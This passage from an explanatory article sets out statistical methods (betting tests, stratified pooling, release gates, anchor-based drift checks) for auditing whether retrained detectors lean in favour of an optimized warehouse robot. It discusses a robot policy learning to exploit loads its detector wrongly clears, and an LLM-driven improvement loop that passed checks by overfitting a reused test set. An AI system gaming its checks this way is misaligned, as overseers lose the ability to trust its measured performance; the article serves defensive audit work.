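A larger k makes the product grow faster over an unbroken run of favourable versions, but shrink more after an unfavourable one. With k = 0.5, an unfavourable version halves the product, and two favourable ones make up for it. With k = 0.9, an unfavourable version removes 90% of the product, and it takes four favourable ones to recover. With k = 1, a single unfavourable version reduces the product to zero permanently.

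If a fraction q of versions favour the robot, the product's logarithm grows fastest when k = 2q − 1, which is the Kelly criterion from gambling. According to *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023), maximizing this growth approximately minimizes the expected time to reach the threshold.

| Share of versions favouring the robot | Best k | Versions needed at the average growth rate |
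|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | about 8 |
| 75% | 0.5 | about 23 |
| 60% | 0.2 | about 149 |

A poor choice of k can make the test useless. With k = 0.5, the product tends to shrink unless more than 63% of versions favour the robot, so the test would probably miss a steady rate of 60%.

The engineers don't know q, but they can estimate it from earlier versions, as *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) suggests for a more general problem. They can also split the initial 1 equally among three gamblers with k at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The gamblers' combined money reaches 20 after seven favourable versions in a row. If the versions favour the policy less consistently, the gambler with k at 0.2 still has money left.

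If the engineers fix the number of versions beforehand, they can use a lower threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how a time limit allows this. For example, with k = 0.5 and at most seven versions, the product can reach 7.5 only if the first five all favour the robot, and the probability of that is at most 1/32. If the engineers continued past the seventh version with the same threshold, the 1/32 limit would no longer be guaranteed.

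A long history without consistent bias can make the test slow to detect bias that starts later. After ten favourable and ten unfavourable versions, the product with k = 0.5 is 0.06, and it would take 15 favourable versions in a row to reach 20. Resetting the product to 1 whenever it gets low would add another 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The engineers could instead plan five separate tests, starting one every ten versions and requiring each to reach 100. The total chance of a false alarm would still be at most 5%, and a new test would need 12 favourable versions in a row to reach 100.

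### Counting wrong flips instead of versions

Reducing each version to a sign discards information, because a version with 15 wrong flips in the robot's favour and 3 against counts the same as one with 10 in favour and 8 against. The engineers can learn more by pooling the wrong flips from all versions.

Suppose that in fair retraining, wrong flips are equally likely to go either way, and the engineers want an 80% chance of detecting a lean with a one-sided 5% test. If a share p of the wrong flips really favour the robot, the number they need is about

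n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

This gives 23 wrong flips for a 75:25 split and 153 for a 60:40 split. The warehouse audit found 18 wrong flips among the optimized robot's 1,000 loads. At that rate, two audits would provide enough flips to detect a 75:25 split, and nine would for a 60:40 split. A one-sided test that uses only the direction each version leans needs at least five versions to reach the 5% level, however lopsided each one is.

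These figures assume that flips are independent. If flips come in groups of five from the same labelling decision, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the engineers need three times as many flips, since 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The figures also assume that fair retraining produces an even split, but one kind of error may be more common than the other. Comparing the optimized policy with a reference policy avoids the even-split assumption.

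### Pooling comparisons between policies

Adding up each policy's errors across all versions can create a false difference between the two policies. In the warehouse audit, for example, the gap in wrong clearances between the two robots nearly disappeared once borderline and clear-cut loads were counted separately.

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test handles this by making each comparison within a stratum, such as borderline loads under version 4, before pooling. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where it tests whether a treatment has no effect in any stratum. In each stratum, let n₁ and n₂ be the two policies' numbers of correctly flagged loads, N their sum, and m the total number wrongly cleared. If the detector treats both policies alike, the expected number of wrong clearances for the optimized policy is

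e = n₁·m / N,

with variance

v = n₁·n₂·m·(N − m) / (N²·(N − 1)).

If a is the actual number, the pooled statistic is

z = Σ(a − e) / √Σv.

In the warehouse audit, the optimized robot had 14 wrong clearances among borderline loads (14.17 expected) and one among clear-cut loads (0.65 expected). The pooled z is 0.1, down from 3 before stratification.

Pooling can also reveal a lean too small to detect in any one version. Suppose each of four versions wrongly clears 8 of the optimized robot's 100 borderline loads and 3 of the early robot's 100. Each version's z is only 1.5, but the pooled z is 3.1. If two of the four leaned the other way by the same amount, the pooled z would be zero, as it should be in a test of consistency.

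This test is valid for a single look at the data, at a planned time. Turner and Grünwald (2023), in *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data*, developed a version that can be checked continuously. Researchers place a bet on each new pair of outcomes, one from each group in the same stratum, and multiply the results across strata. In a simulation with three very different strata, every method that kept the strata separate detected a difference more often than a method that ignored them. The test detects differences in either direction, so the engineers would still have to check which policy gained.

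### Retraining until the detector passes

The engineers may want to use the test as a release gate, which a new version must pass before it goes into use. The danger is that they retrain after every failure until something passes. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the basic calculation. If every attempt is bad and passes with probability η, the chance that at least one of G independent attempts passes is

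1 − (1 − η)^G.

A test with 80% power passes a bad version 20% of the time. With three bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 49%, and with ten it is 89%. The version that passes may favour the policy as much as the others and have passed by chance.

Limiting the number of attempts makes this risk manageable. To keep the total chance of passing a bad version at 20% over three attempts, each test needs about 93% power. For a 75:25 split, this requires 34 wrong flips per attempt instead of 23. The engineers should publish the limit, the threshold and the rule for counting flips before they start, and report failed attempts along with the one that passed.

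Reusing the same audited loads for every attempt is also a problem, because the engineers can learn what those loads require. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tested this with a language model that proposed changes to a classifier over 200 rounds. A rule that accepted the best-scoring change in each round, using the same 2,000 test cases throughout, accepted 75 changes that brought no real improvement across 30 runs, nearly a fifth of all the changes it accepted. Their method, REUSE, returned only the decision to accept or reject, without the scores, and required stronger evidence as the search continued. It accepted no such changes, and the final improvement was almost the same, at 7.02 percentage points compared with 7.04.

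The warehouse auditors could likewise tell the engineers only whether a version passed. It would be safer still to have a second group of auditors, whose earlier judgments the engineers have never seen, then test the passing version on newly sampled loads.

### When the auditors change

If the auditors gradually become more lenient about loads at the edge of the walkway, they will start to mistake wrong clearances for overbreadth fixes. The audit would then show less of a lean towards the policy, even though the detector had not improved.

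Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, addresses the same problem for language models that judge other models. The method keeps a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors, and regularly has the current judge rescore them. Since the items don't change, a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels indicates that the judge has changed. A betting test monitors this gap. Li replaced one Gemini model with another that gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five ordinary items, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, it detected the change in only four. An ordinary z-test repeated after every new observation raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

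The warehouse engineers can mix in old images for which someone measured the remaining width on site. If auditors begin to call known blockages harmless, their recent judgments need checking. Keeping an automated auditor on one version may not be enough, since *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that even supposedly fixed versions of commercial models can change. The engineers also have to replace these anchor images when the guideline changes, because the labels reflect the old standard.

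### False alarms and misses

Blocking a fair version leaves the old detector in use, which keeps reporting loads in their marked bays and penalizing the robot for leaving them there. The old detector may also keep missing exploits that the new version would have caught.

The share of blocked versions that are fair depends on how many versions lean towards the robot. Suppose ten of 100 lean, and the gate tests each version separately with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. It would block about eight leaning versions and four or five fair ones. If only two of the 100 lean, about three-quarters of the blocked versions would be fair. The betting test limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole history to 5%, but it may need many versions to detect a lean.

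A well-designed gate can limit false alarms to borderline versions. In one experiment by Sun, Zeng and Wang, AI agents decided whether to launch new product features, and the gate had to reject any version of an agent that would launch useless features too often. It rejected 30 updates, of which 28 exceeded the 4.52% limit and the other two were just under it, at about 4.35%. The gate tested every update on newly simulated data and became stricter with each attempt. The analysts still achieved 96% of the statistical power they could have had if the developers had known every version's true error rate.

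Misses are usually worse when the robot will train against the new detector, because it can learn to produce more of the loads that the detector wrongly clears. The next retraining then uses images of the robot's behaviour, and the lean may grow, much as acceptance rose from round to round in Xie and Zhang's model. If the robot's policy is fixed, a miss does less damage, and the engineers can use a more lenient gate.

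The engineers don't have to accept or reject all the changes together. If the gate blocks a version because of loads at the edge of the walkway, they can retrain with the new labels for the marked bays and the old labels for the edge. The retrained version still has to pass the gate, and it counts as another attempt.
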